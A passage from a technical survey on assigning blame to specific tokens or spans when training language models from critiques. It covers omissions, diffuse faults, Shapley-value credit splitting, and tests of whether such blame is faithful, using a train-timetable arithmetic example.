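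A small edit can also correct a serious error, such as changing "25" to "35", so the size of an edit is a poor guide to how strongly to penalise the error. *LocQE* (2026), which estimates translation quality from editors' changes, subtracts an extra 20 points from its similarity score when an editor had to correct a number or a web address.

Equally good revisions may change different words. One reviser of the train response might replace "in time" with "too late", while another writes "not in time". Comparing each revision with the original would assign blame to two words in the first case but none in the second, where the reviser only inserted a word.

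Blaming deleted and replaced words doesn't account for insertions. In another of Akyürek and colleagues' examples, a plan for putting soap in a dishwasher leaves out opening the dispenser, and the repair adds that step. An insertion often corrects an omission, so it has no counterpart in the original, but it does have a position. Because a model writes from left to right, a trainer can make "not" more likely at the point where the model wrote "in" instead, without treating "in time" as a faulty phrase. This is an advantage over marking errors by hand. *Correct Me If You Can* (2020) points out that annotators who can only mark words in a translation have no way to mark an omission or a wrong word order.

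Finally, the reviser may ignore the critique. If it responds to "the conversion is wrong" by changing "1 hour" to "one hour", the program assigns blame to "1" and cannot detect that the error is still there. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained mainly for reasoning often began solving the problem again instead of comparing the two solutions. Someone therefore has to check the revision before using the edits. Yang and colleagues keep a replacement only if at least one of 32 continuations reaches the right answer, and Yakovleva and colleagues discard responses that still break the instruction after ten rounds.

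### Smaller edits and more editors

Asking for as few changes as possible should reduce unnecessary edits, and the request works best when it is specific. Yakovleva and colleagues tell GPT-5 to find the earliest character at which the response breaks the instruction and to keep everything before it identical. A program can enforce this rule by rejecting any revision that changes the text before that character.

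The evidence for minimal edits comes from training results, and none of these studies measured whether asking for minimal edits makes the blame more accurate. Yang and colleagues' single-step repairs did better than complete rewrites, but the two also differed in how much of the new text the model imitated. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, adding Claude 2's minimally edited solutions to the training data beat adding the reference solutions by only 0.2 to 0.9 points.

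Another way to remove unnecessary edits is to collect several independent revisions and keep the changes they share. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), three professional translators separately corrected the same machine translations. Spans that two of them changed counted as minor errors, and spans that all three changed counted as major ones. These marks covered most of the 13 critical errors that the researchers had planted in the texts. The study did not measure how many of the other marks were correct, and showing the marks to other translators did not consistently make them faster.

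In the train response, a vote like this would drop "1" if only one of three revisers preferred "one". If two revisers wrote "too late" and the third wrote "not in time", "in time" would still have two votes. But all three would change "15:35" and "15:55", so these inherited errors would count as major, like "25". More revisers make it clearer which words have to change, but finding where the error began still requires stopping at the first repair.

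## When the fault has no single place

The critic of the train response also complained that it doesn't mention delays, and none of the methods so far handles that complaint well. A critic can't quote a missing remark, and a reviser who inserts one leaves the original words untouched. A fault like this, which no single span contains, is a diffuse fault.

### Kinds of diffuse fault

Omissions are the simplest kind of fault with no single place. The critic doesn't refer to any words in the response, and the repair adds words without changing any. A remark about delays might fit well right after the arrival time, but that place is a gap between two tokens.

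Tone and emphasis belong to a passage as a whole. Suppose a response correctly tells the traveller that they can't get to the meeting, but spends five sentences on the station café and half a sentence on the meeting. Each sentence is acceptable on its own, and several rewrites would satisfy a critic who complained about the emphasis. Sometimes a critic can quote an example, such as "obviously" in a condescending answer, but the rest may still be just as condescending without that word.

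Faults of order and length also have no single place. If the verdict comes last and the traveller wanted it first, the critic can point to the verdict, but the same words would be fine at the top. If a yes-or-no question gets a 300-word answer, some words have to go, but many different cuts would work.

Two passages can also contradict each other even when each is acceptable alone. Suppose a travel plan includes "Take the 14:10 train" and later "Meet Ana at the station café at 14:30 before you leave". The conflict first appears in the later sentence, but changing either one removes it.

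An inherited error still starts in one place. In the train response, that place is "25", and the two false times and the false verdict follow from it.

The table shows whether each kind of fault has a responsible span in the three senses that the first section distinguished.

| Fault | Words the critic refers to | Words where the fault begins | Words that must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | none | none, only a gap | none, but the response needs new words |
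| Tone or emphasis | the whole passage, or an example from it | usually none in particular | several alternative sets |
| Poor order | the misplaced passage | the place where it should have come | none, but the passage must move |
| Excessive length | the whole response | usually none in particular | any cuts that save enough |
| Contradiction | both passages | the later passage | either passage |
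| Inherited error | whichever words the critic mentions | the original mistake | the mistake and all that relies on it |

### How common omissions are

Complaints about missing content are clearly common, though exact rates are hard to find. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) lists critiques of summaries by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and those of low-scoring summaries repeatedly mention poor coverage, as in "Accurate but lacks coverage and context." A reader can't tell what to add from "Lacks coverage depth", but another critique identifies the missing content as "trip details and wife's perspective".

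In translation, *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary* (2022) cites human evaluations that found omissions more often than additions.

Rubrics give another rough indication. When Xia and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, every sampled response missed the same criteria, on average 3.2 per medical question and 2.3 per science question. Not all of these misses are omissions. In one of the paper's examples, a model answers a question about a premature baby with bloody stools and misses four of five criteria. It misses two because it recommends endoscopy instead of an abdominal X-ray, which is a statement a critic can quote, and two because it doesn't give the required reasons for choosing the X-ray.

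Critiques seem to mention most of the omissions their writers consider important, even when the response contains no text to attach the complaint to. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), annotators wrote feedback on summaries of Reddit posts and reported that 92.0% of it covered every important shortcoming.

### Quoting something anyway

A critic that can only output quotes may blame an omission on words that are present. In an example from Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o blamed the phrases "first time author" and "finding a good editor" because a summary left out a writer's fear of rejection.

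The instructions make this outcome likely. GPT-4o must consider what important information is missing, but it can output only a critique, good spans and poor spans, and every span must be a phrase from the summary. It may return an empty list of poor spans, but it can also follow the instructions by marking a harmless phrase as poor because it takes up space that the missing information could have used.

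Penalising the words about being a first-time author makes some sense if the summary has a strict length limit, because something must be cut to make room for the fear of rejection. But cutting many other phrases would also make room, and if being a first-time author matters to the story, penalising those words may create a second omission.

In code, blaming nearby words can work better. In another of the paper's examples, a program has to decide whether two strings of brackets balance when joined in one order or the other. The model's program never tests the joined strings. The critique points out the missing checks and blames an existing loop over the first string. After training on that blame, the model rewrote the loop and the program passed all its tests, while a model trained with a single score of −2 still left the checks out.

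The loop had to change for the program to work, so it was responsible in at least one sense. The phrases in the summary could have stayed if there had been room for another clause. A critic that quotes the response could label each quote as either faulty or merely close to something missing, so that training penalises only the faulty ones.

### Leaving the fault unmarked

The most cautious option is to mark no span for a diffuse fault and let a score for the whole response reflect it, but this works only if the method uses such a score. Wang and colleagues' method doesn't. Each token's reward is its label plus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. If GPT-4o marked no faulty spans in a summary whose only fault is an omission, the summary's good phrases would still get +1, and training would reinforce an incomplete summary.

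Annotators of translations avoid this problem by giving an overall score as well. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme in which annotators first mark the errors and then rate the whole text from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the resulting rankings of 13 translation systems with those from an earlier expert evaluation. Rankings based on the overall ratings agreed with the expert evaluation on 94.9% of the pairs of systems. Rankings based only on the marked spans, with −5 for a major error and −1 for a minor one, agreed less well. The test concerned rankings, so it doesn't show that combining marks with an overall score is best for training, but it suggests that the marks miss something the annotators notice.

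The drawback of a whole-response score is that GRPO shares the credit for mentioning delays among all the words of a rollout. If no rollout mentions delays, that criterion adds zero to every reward, so the model learns nothing from it.

### Marking the place where words are missing

A method can give an omission a location if it can mark gaps as well as words. Annotation schemes vary in how precisely they do this. Kocmi and colleagues add a "missing" tag to each translation, which annotators mark when content is absent. This is quick, and it also works for translated audio and video because annotators never have to mark the source text. The tag shows that the translation lacks something, but not where the missing content belongs.

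When a translation leaves something out, the annotators for *SiniticMTError* (2025), a set of translations into Chinese languages, add the missing words to a corrected copy. They highlight the added words, label them as an omission, and rate its severity. This takes more work, but it records both the position of the omission and the missing words, which a trainer needs.

A third possibility is to mark the source. *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary* describes a German translation that leaves out "after landing". The paper's method removes phrases from the source one at a time and checks whether the translation becomes more probable. If removing "after landing" has this effect, the translator probably skipped that phrase. This works because a translation should cover everything in its source. A response to a question has no such source, although a rubric can serve as one if it lists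 what the response should cover.

An insertion point can be ambiguous even when the omission is certain. The remark about delays could follow the arrival time, the time at the end of the walk, or the verdict. A method that allows only one position may penalise a model for choosing another sensible one.

### Raising words that the model did not write

Scoring passes can handle omissions if they compare all possible next tokens. Suppose the critique of the train response is "Say what happens if the train is late." The response has a full stop after "15:35". With illustrative probabilities, adding the critique to the context might change the predictions at that position as follows:

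| Next token | Without the critique | With the critique | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "." | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.41 |
| "if" (as in "if it is on time") | 0.01 | 0.30 | +3.40 |
| all others | 0.09 | 0.10 | +0.11 |

A method that scores only the tokens in the response would assign slight blame to a full stop, which is useless to a reader and nearly useless for training. The clear signal is on "if", which the model didn't write. Training can raise the probability of "if" at this point, and in a later rollout the model may write it and continue the thought.

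Xia and colleagues call this behaviour injection. Their method, CriPO, applies it to unexplored criteria, the ones that no rollout in the group meets. It takes the rollout with the highest advantage, because that one should need the fewest changes. The model acts as its own teacher by rereading this rollout with the unmet criteria in view and an instruction to revise the text accordingly. Training then moves the model's ordinary predictions towards the teacher's. For a rollout y* and unmet criteria C, the loss is

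$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x, y^*, C, y^*_{<t}) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid x, y^*_{<t})\big)$$

where T is a selected set of positions, and the teacher stays fixed during the update.

The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Here it weights each token by the teacher's probability, so a token that is likely under the teacher but unlikely under the student adds a lot to the divergence. At the full stop in the example, the divergence is about 0.79 in this direction and 0.32 in the other. Xia and colleagues chose this direction to encourage the student to explore tokens that the teacher rates as likely.

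CriPO selects positions by ranking the tokens by divergence and keeping the smallest set that accounts for 95% of the total. In the first batch of medical questions with Qwen3-4B, this set contained 34.6% of the tokens. Xia and colleagues consider most of the small changes at other positions to be side effects of changing the prompt.

The signal is therefore concentrated, but hardly on a single insertion point, since 34.6% of an 800-token response is about 277 tokens. Several missing criteria can each belong in a different place. A teacher may also favour the same missing remark at every sentence boundary, because the text is fixed and the remark never appears. The method is better suited to changing what the model writes than to showing a reader where something is missing.

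To check that the teacher could supply the missing content, Xia and colleagues had it write four new responses per question and kept the best. These met 43% to 64% of the criteria the student had missed, and their rewards were 14 to 20 points higher. This is encouraging, but it measures the teacher's writing, while training uses only its predictions on the student's text. The earlier results on scoring passes showed that a model can often do things when it writes that are barely detectable in its predictions on a fixed text.

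Injection left fewer test questions with at least one criterion that every rollout missed. The share of such questions was 2.8 percentage points lower than with ordinary GRPO in medicine and 5.5 points lower in science. The effect on overall scores varied more. In a comparison after 200 training steps, injection alone raised the average over five benchmarks from 43.7 to 46.8 with Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 59.4 to 60.2 with Qwen3-4B.

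A response can also deserve credit for an omission, as when it meets a criterion by not naming a particular immune deficiency. Xia and colleagues conclude that correcting the advantages can't fix such a case, because there is no token to select. CriPO doesn't do a full comparison of next tokens, which in principle could help too, by finding where a revision would insert the unwanted name and making that name less likely there.

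### Blaming a whole passage

When a critique is about tone or emphasis, it may make sense to mark a whole sentence or paragraph. If a critic finds an explanation condescending, marking all of it reflects the complaint more accurately than marking only the word "obviously". It also shows the reader which part to rewrite.

When a whole passage is marked for its tone, training penalizes the correct facts in it as much as the tone. Some of this averages out if other rollouts state the same facts politely, but a broad mark still loses much of the precision that makes span-level blame attractive. Wang and colleagues' experiment with denser labels, which covered about 70% of the tokens in summaries, is a reason to avoid marking too much.

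Penalising a whole passage is a poor choice when the fault is where the passage appears. If a correct verdict comes too late in the response, penalising it makes that verdict less likely. It would be better to treat the misplaced passage as an omission from its proper place. For the late verdict, this means making its first words more likely at the start of the response and leaving the later copy alone.

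Excessive length can work the same way. A response that is too long has usually passed several points where it could have stopped. A model ends a response by generating a special end token, so training can make that token more likely at those points without penalizing any particular sentence that follows. Both remedies depend on a critic or teacher that can identify a suitable position, and the evidence for CriPO doesn't establish that a scoring pass can do so reliably.

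### Dividing the blame

When several passages produce a fault together, a method can divide the blame among them. The usual way is to calculate Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. A passage's Shapley value is the average change in the total score when that passage is added, taken over every possible order of adding the passages.

In the travel plan, the train sentence and the café sentence are harmless separately but cost one point together:

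| Order in which the sentences are added | Change from the train sentence | Change from the café sentence |
|---|---|---|
| train, then café | 0 | −1 |
| café, then train | −1 | 0 |
| Average | −½ | −½ |

For N passages and a function v that scores any subset of them, the share of passage i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \text{others}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

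The bracket is the change from adding passage i to the set S, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two passages, S can be only two sets, each with weight ½.

The shares always add up to the full text's score minus the score of an empty text. Simpler methods don't guarantee this. If we delete one sentence at a time from the travel plan, each deletion recovers the whole lost point, so the two sentences get −1 each, or −2 in total for a one-point loss. If a response makes the same false statement twice and loses one point for it, deleting either copy changes nothing, so both get 0. The Shapley value gives −½ to each sentence in both cases.

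Grammar can spread one error across two places. Kocmi and colleagues give an example in which a translator chose the wrong German verb for "entered". The correct verb also needs a different auxiliary, so annotators marked two separate words for one mistake. Scoring by the number of marks penalises the translation twice, which can be avoided by dividing one penalty between the marks.

Dividing blame equally between conflicting passages isn't always the best training signal. "Take the 14:10 train" was sound advice when the model wrote it, and the conflict arose with the café sentence. Penalizing only the café sentence discourages the model from suggesting that meeting after recommending the train. But if the user had asked to meet Ana at 14:30, the train sentence would need to change instead. Equal shares are reasonable when neither the question nor the critique makes clear which passage should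 change.

### Shapley values in training

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to divide a whole-response reward among tokens, phrases or sentences. A reward model scores versions of the response with different parts replaced by blank space. The method uses these scores to calculate each part's share, which it assigns as a reward at the part's last token. In a film review, for example, "moving" gets +4.0, "disturbing" gets −0.5, and "sit", in the phrase "disturbing to sit through", gets −1.8. The shares add up to the original reward, and the researchers prove that this redistribution leaves the best possible policy unchanged.

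An exact calculation requires a score for every subset of the parts. Ten sentences have 1,024 subsets, and 20 have more than a million. SCAR therefore groups related parts and, when evaluating a part, includes or omits each of the other groups as a whole. With this approximation, called the Owen value, the number of scores grows with the square of the number of parts instead of exponentially.

The table compares the average rewards after training with three ways of assigning the reward.

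| Task | All at the end | Spread evenly | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

These rewards come from the kind of model that guided the training, so separate judges are a useful check. A judge model preferred SCAR's summaries to those from ordinary training 61.2% of the time, and SCAR's responses to instructions 56.3% of the time. The gains are real but smaller than the rewards for summaries suggest. The judge compared only the trained models' outputs, so these results don't show whether the shares fall on the right words.

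SCAR divides a score and uses no critique, but the same calculation could divide the blame for a complaint. A judge would read each partial version of the response and decide whether the complaint still applied. This would suit the travel plan, which has only four versions to read, including the empty one. It would work less well where a partial text makes no sense. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this limit for mathematics, where a program that checks only the final answer can't score a solution with parts missing.

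Leaving removed text blank also causes trouble with inherited errors. If we blank out "1 hour 25 minutes" in the train response, the false times and verdict remain. If each false statement loses one point, each of the four gets a share of −1, so the original error gets no more blame than the errors that follow from it. Cao and colleagues describe a better alternative that takes more computation, in which the model rewrites the removed parts instead of leaving them blank.

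The difference can be large. Suppose that the model makes no new mistakes but always calculates from whatever comes earlier in the text. Keeping the false conversion leads to all four false statements, while keeping only "in time" leads to one. The Shapley values are then:

| Words kept in the response | False statements that result | Blame with rewriting | Blame with blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 hour 25 minutes" | 4 | −2.08 | −1 |
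| "15:35" | 3 | −1.08 | −1 |
| "15:55" | 2 | −0.58 | −1 |
| "in time" | 1 | −0.25 | −1 |

With rewriting, the original mistake gets just over half the blame, and each later item in the chain gets a smaller share than the one before. This split depends on counting every false statement. If only the final verdict matters, the four false items again share the blame equally, because keeping any one of them is enough to make the verdict wrong.

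Neither version helps with omissions, because only words in the response can receive a share. If mentioning delays would have raised the response's score from 7 to 8, the shares of its existing sentences still add up to 7, and the lost point isn't assigned to any of them.

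## Testing whether the blame is faithful

Blame is plausible if a careful reader agrees that the marked words are at fault. It is faithful if those words made the response fail, so that different words in their place would probably have led to a good response. Gold spans, human approval rates and judge models all measure plausibility, because they record whether the blame matches a person's or a model's judgment.

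Blame can be plausible without being faithful. Blaming "25" in the train response is plausible, because 95 minutes is not 1 hour 25 minutes. But suppose the model answers "in time" for almost everyone. If we corrected "25" to "35", it would write 15:45 and 16:05 and still answer "in time", so "25" would be a real error that did not cause the wrong verdict. Faithful blame can also look implausible. If the response had opened with "Quick answer:", few readers would mark those words, but the model might have checked its arithmetic without them.

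Some methods that sound causal only measure plausibility. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* has a model assess whether a minimal repair of a step would have prevented the failure, but nobody makes the repair and reruns the task. The reference labels are expert judgments made in the same way, so a high score means the model's judgments match the experts' judgments about what would have happened.

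Testing faithfulness requires evidence about outcomes. The easiest test checks whether the blame is correlated with success at all, and the most demanding one changes the blamed words and reruns the model.

### Whether the score tracks success

The value of a token is the chance that the response ends up right if the model writes that token and then continues as usual. A faithful score for a token would equal the change in that chance from just before the token to just after it. Suppose the model has written "95 minutes is 1 hour" and has a 0.39 chance of answering the train question correctly. After "25" the chance drops to 0.05, which is above 0 only because the model occasionally corrects such a mistake. After "in time" it is 0. The changes of −0.34 and −0.05 add up to −0.39. In a correct response from the same starting point, the chance would rise to 1, so the changes would add up to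 +0.61.

Exact scores would therefore separate correct responses from incorrect ones perfectly. To see how close real scores come to this, we can average them over each response and calculate the AUC, the chance that a random correct response scores above a random incorrect one. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5.

In *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (2026), Nguyen, Liu and colleagues at Salesforce applied this test to solutions that the open model gpt-oss-20b wrote for the 2025 AIME. A judge model read each solution along with the reference solution and the verdict, then wrote a helpful explanation and a plausible but wrong one. A token's score was essentially the log of the ratio between its probability given the helpful explanation and its probability given wrong explanations of the same problem.

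The AUC was 0.505 (95% confidence interval 0.483 to 0.524). After adjusting for length, it was 0.474, which slightly favours wrong solutions. Using the same explanation in both roles, which removes all the content, gave 0.503. The feedback therefore contributed nothing measurable to this comparison.

A judge given the same inputs picked the better solution in 51 of 54 cases (94%), so the information needed to tell the solutions apart was available. But the inputs for writing feedback included the verdict on each solution, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the judge in this small pilot also saw the verdicts. The judge was also a different model from the one that did the scoring.

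A simpler score, which compares the helpful explanation with no explanation, shows why a negative number should not always be treated as blame. The explanation made the model's own wording less likely whether or not the solution was right, so the score averaged −0.050 per token on wrong solutions and −0.033 on right ones. In two sets of solutions, more than 99% of the correct ones had a negative total.

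### When a log-ratio would measure a token's value

There is a good theoretical reason to expect a log-ratio to work. Let q₁(v | s) be the probability that the model writes token v at point s in responses that go on to succeed, and let q₀(v | s) be the same probability in responses that go on to fail. Bayes' rule gives

$$q_1(v \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, v)\,P(v \mid s)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

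and the same expression with "failure" in place of "success" for q₀. Dividing one by the other cancels P(v | s), and taking logs leaves

$$\ln\frac{q_1}{q_0} = \ln\frac{p_v}{1-p_v} - \ln\frac{p_s}{1-p_s}$$

where p_v is the chance of success once the model has written v, and p_s is the chance just before. The first term on the right rises with p_v, and the second is the same for every token. At any given point in a response, this log-ratio therefore ranks the possible tokens by their value. (Shen and colleagues used Bayes' rule to show how well a token predicts the feedback. This identity shows how well it predicts success.)

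Suppose that after "95 minutes is 1 hour" the model writes "35" with probability 0.4 and "25" with probability 0.6. It then succeeds 90% of the time after "35" and 5% of the time after "25". Its overall chance of success is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39, as before.

| Token | Share of successful responses | Share of failed responses | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "35" | 0.92 | 0.07 | +2.64 |
| "25" | 0.08 | 0.93 | −2.50 |

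The identity holds only if q₁ and q₀ describe the successes and failures of the same model at the same point. A scoring pass with feedback in the context estimates what the model would write given one text or another. It doesn't sample successes and failures, so labeling the texts "helpful" and "wrong" doesn't make the estimates equal to q₁ and q₀.

The texts may also differ in ways unrelated to success. In the AIME experiment, the helpful explanations hid some of the numbers to discourage copying and often included formatting advice, while the wrong ones stated their numbers outright. For the train question, the wrong explanation might contain "1 hour 25 minutes" and the helpful one only "convert the minutes carefully". The score would then depend partly on which text contains a number to copy.

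Even a correct ranking is not quite enough for training, because the size of each advantage also matters. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of three tokens with values 0, 1 and 2 and scores 0, 1 and 4. The scores rank the tokens correctly, but if training moves probability from the middle token to the other two in equal parts, the average score rises while the average value stays the same.

### What passing this test proves

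The same researchers found a case where the score tracks success. They had Qwen3-8B answer biology questions, then rescored its responses with one added sentence that gave the correct answer. The AUC was 0.924 when the model answered directly and 0.813 when it reasoned first. When they compared only responses to the same question, the AUCs were 0.833 and 0.709, respectively. Training on these scores worked, whereas training on the AIME scores did worse than using outcomes alone.

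This result is good evidence that the score contains useful information, but weak evidence that it locates errors. With the correct answer in its context, a model assigns a higher probability to a matching final answer and a lower probability to any other. A few tokens at the end could therefore account for most of the separation, even if the scores on the reasoning were meaningless. The lower AUC for responses with reasoning fits this explanation, since the final answer is a smaller part of them.

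Maniparambil and colleagues report a similar result. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a mathematics solution was correct from summaries of its token scores. When Qwen3-1.7B reread its own solutions, the classifier's AUC on the two difficulty levels was 0.69 and 0.75 if the model saw only the correct answer, but 0.57 and 0.58 if it saw the full reference solution. The classifier did just as well when the model saw the solution to an unrelated problem instead of the reference. The answer alone gives less information than the full solution about where an argument went wrong, yet the token scores it produced predicted correctness better.

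An AUC computed from each response's average score cannot detect blame that falls on the wrong words. Scoring every token +1 in a correct response and −1 in a wrong one gives an AUC of 1 but doesn't show where the error is. Shuffling the scores within each response also leaves the averages, and therefore the AUC, unchanged.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a score which fails for whole responses must also fail for tokens. This is true of a score meant to measure the value of every token, but it is too strong for a method that uses the score only near a quoted error, because thousands of irrelevant tokens can hide a useful signal in one sentence. In a related analysis, they found that 57% to 71% of the total size of the token advantages fell on the 10% of tokens where the model was least certain what to write next.

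Response length can distort the AUC. Wrong solutions to Maniparambil's logic puzzles were so much longer than right ones that length alone gave an AUC of 0.71, so it is better to compare responses to the same question. In same-question comparisons with the reference solution in view, the AUCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.63, and every confidence interval included 0.5. However, each set had only 28 to 49 problems, so these comparisons could have missed a modest effect.

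The other is wrong verdicts from the checker. Nguyen and colleagues audited 49 cases in which many of the model's attempts agreed on an answer that differed from the reference answer. In 18 cases the two answers were equivalent, so the checker had marked correct solutions as wrong.

### Scoring with feedback on another response

A critique tends to share the response's wording and subject. If it mentions the conversion, the walk and the 16:00 meeting, it may make those words in the response more likely simply by mentioning them. The score would then measure how well the response matches the critique's description of it.

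Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which a model chooses 0 or 1, writes down its choice as feedback, and gets one point if the choice and the feedback match. The model gets a perfect score whichever number it chooses, so the score doesn't favour either one.

To remove this circularity, they scored each response with feedback on a different response to the same problem. They split the responses to each problem into two groups at random, then gave each response feedback that the judge had written after reading responses from the other group.

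When both explanations concerned the response being scored, the AUC was 0.588 (confidence interval 0.500 to 0.673). With feedback on other responses, it was 0.512 for explanations that hid some numbers and 0.416 for a pair of explanations that contrasted a correct fact with an incorrect one. The 0.416 rose to 0.587 when the researchers compared only solutions to the same problem. Because the score's direction depends on how the responses are grouped, it is not a reliable guide to correctness.

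The fall from 0.588 to 0.512 could mean that circularity inflated the original score, but the confidence intervals overlap, and there is another possible explanation. Feedback on a different response leaves out the most useful part of a critique, which is what went wrong in this response. If another response to the train question converted the minutes correctly but forgot the walk, its critique would be "You left out the walk to the meeting," which is true and specific but doesn't help find "25".

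The exchange is therefore a fair test for general advice or reference solutions, which should apply to any response, but not for a critique meant to identify a particular mistake. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar distinction when they describe the result as a different score rather than a corrected version of the original.

Independent feedback can also favour the wrong answer. If nine out of ten responses to the train question contain "1 hour 25 minutes", feedback that rewards agreement with another response will usually reward the mistake.

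As a better control, the critic could write a second critique of the same response, in the same style and of the same length, that objects to a correct sentence, for example by claiming that the walk does not take 20 minutes. If the score falls just as sharply at that sentence, it depends on where the critic objects, whether or not the objection is true. Maniparambil and colleagues' test with human labels suggests that this would often happen, since the score counted against the faulty step only when the critique pointed inside it. A placebo critique of an unrelated response cannot reveal this because it doesn't object to any particular sentence in the response being scored.

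### Changing only the blamed words

The most direct test of faithful blame is to replace the blamed words, let the model continue, and see whether the fault disappears. Success means little on its own, because a second attempt sometimes avoids the fault anyway. The test needs a control in which the same model continues after a similar change elsewhere in the response.

Maniparambil and colleagues' resumption test comes closest to doing this with critiques, but it changed the location and the information together. Half of the necessary comparisons are therefore missing, as the success rates on problems that the model had never solved in eight attempts show:

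| Where the continuation starts | Cue only | Cue and critique |
|---|---|---|
| at the flagged sentence | missing | 9.3% |
| at a fixed depth | 4.3% | missing |

If the flagged sentence with only a cue also gave about 9%, the location would explain the gain. If the critique gave about 9% at a fixed depth, the gain would come from its content, and the model might have done equally well with the blame in the wrong place. The second outcome is plausible because the critic had seen the reference solution, so its explanation may have contained part of the answer.

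Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, includes the missing kind of control, though for programs and without critiques. The blame comes from tests. For each line ℓ of a failed program, the suspicion score is

$$s(\ell) = \frac{n_f(\ell)}{\sqrt{N_f\,[\,n_f(\ell) + n_p(\ell)\,]}}$$

where N_f is the number of failing tests, and n_f and n_p are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the line. A line that every failing test runs and no passing test runs scores 1. If two passing tests and both of two failing tests run it, it scores 0.71.

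Three models then tried to repair 177 failed programs. They rewrote the most suspicious lines, rewrote the same number of lines elsewhere, or wrote a new program without seeing the old one, with 16 attempts of each kind per program.

| What the model rewrote | Attempts that passed | Attempts that changed nothing | Passed, if the program changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| the suspicious lines | 4.3% | 48.9% | 8.5% |
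| other lines | 1.1% | 41.4% | 1.9% |
| the whole program | 10.1% | 10.2% | 11.3% |

Rewriting the suspicious lines worked about four times as often as rewriting other lines, as expected if the blame is faithful. The difference was 3.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 6.2. But it was not statistically significant for any single model, and Jha calls the effect of location suggestive.

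The success of fresh attempts doesn't prove that the blame was wrong. A model filling a gap in existing code often writes the same lines again, because the code on both sides makes them likely. Widening the gap from about one line to five nearly stopped this repetition, but fresh attempts still did better. A repair rate therefore needs a comparison with the success rate of fresh attempts, because some repairs could succeed only because the model had another try.

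Jha also found that the control text must be able to affect the result. In an early version, the randomly chosen lines sometimes contained only comments, which cannot affect whether a program works. Similarly, a fair control for "25" in the train response would be another number or calculation, not "so the".

The method located the suspicious lines partly with tests that a programmer would not normally have. With only the ordinary tests, it could locate a fault in 9% of 488 failed programs, mainly because many of them passed every test that a user could see. Starting from a written critique avoids that limit, but the critique may be wrong in ways that a failed test is not.

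*EDIT* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses random steps as a control in written reasoning. The model in the study marks exam answers. After each step of its reasoning, the researchers add the words that introduce the final mark and read the probability of each possible mark. A step gets the blame if it moves the expected mark away from the correct one. In one example, the model correctly credits two points on a four-mark question, but the expected mark falls at a later step, where the model rejects two valid phrases because their wording differs from the marking scheme.

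The researchers report that this way of choosing steps worked better than choosing them at random. The random control is needed because the model making the repair could see a checklist prepared with knowledge of the correct mark, and that information may improve the rest of the reasoning whichever step is repaired.

Studies of agents also need comparisons. Most of the successful repairs in *CausalFlow* (2026) changed only one statement, tool argument or condition. Such small edits make it less likely that the method simply solved the tasks afresh, but they don't show how many of the runs would have succeeded after an edit elsewhere or a second attempt.

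*Repair or Resample?* (2026) compares repairs with reruns on 536 failed web tasks that required several models to work together. Giving the models feedback and up to three new attempts did no better than rerunning the task up to three times without feedback. Repairing a chosen step and regenerating what followed did better, with a success rate of 20.15% against 6.90% for rerunning, according to Jha's discussion of the study.

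In one of those failures, the agents had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve, but the web pages they retrieved did not contain the weather data. All three kinds of new attempt lacked the data too, so rewording the final answer could not have fixed the failure, however plausible the blame.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) grades diagnoses of agent failures by making the proposed repair and replaying the task, after first checking that the failure recurs without a repair. When the researchers tried to collect failures from stronger agents, they found only three that seemed systematic, and those tasks succeeded on 60%, 80% and 80% of replays with no repair. Without this check, a diagnosis of any of these failures would have looked good whatever it blamed.

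Replaying can also test the diagnosis of an omission. In 17 of the 33 hardest tasks in *ReplayRCA*, the agent had failed to open an attachment. These failures had no faulty statement to replace, yet they were easier to repair than the others, with an average score of +50.2 compared with +27.6.

None of these studies tests a free-text critique's blame by replacing only the blamed words and comparing the result with that of an equally large change elsewhere in the same response. The evidence that such blame is faithful is therefore still indirect, even for critics that quote real errors accurately.

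### Noise in the replay

Repair tests usually produce few successes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 9.3% and 4.3% at the usual 5% significance level, we would need about 400 independent continuations for each version. Continuations of the same response are not fully independent, so we would actually need more. These tests can show whether a method's blame is faithful on average much more easily than they can show whether a particular mark is faithful.

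Replaying a response also adds noise. To test a token, researchers typically feed the text before it back into the model, force either that token or an alternative, and compare how often the continuations succeed. If all four continuations from "25" fail and all four from "35" succeed, the estimated credit for "25" is 0 − 1 = −1.

This procedure assumes that feeding the text back restores the state the model was in when it first wrote it. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) shows that this is only approximately true. Computers round the results of long sums, so the order of the additions can change the last digits. That order depends on how the software groups its work. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything written afterwards may differ.

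Matteson estimated credit for tokens in solutions to grade-school math problems. Matteson tested tokens where the model had nearly chosen a different one. One set of continuations started from the model's saved internal state, a second repeated the first exactly, and a third started from text fed back into the model. All three sets used the same random seeds.

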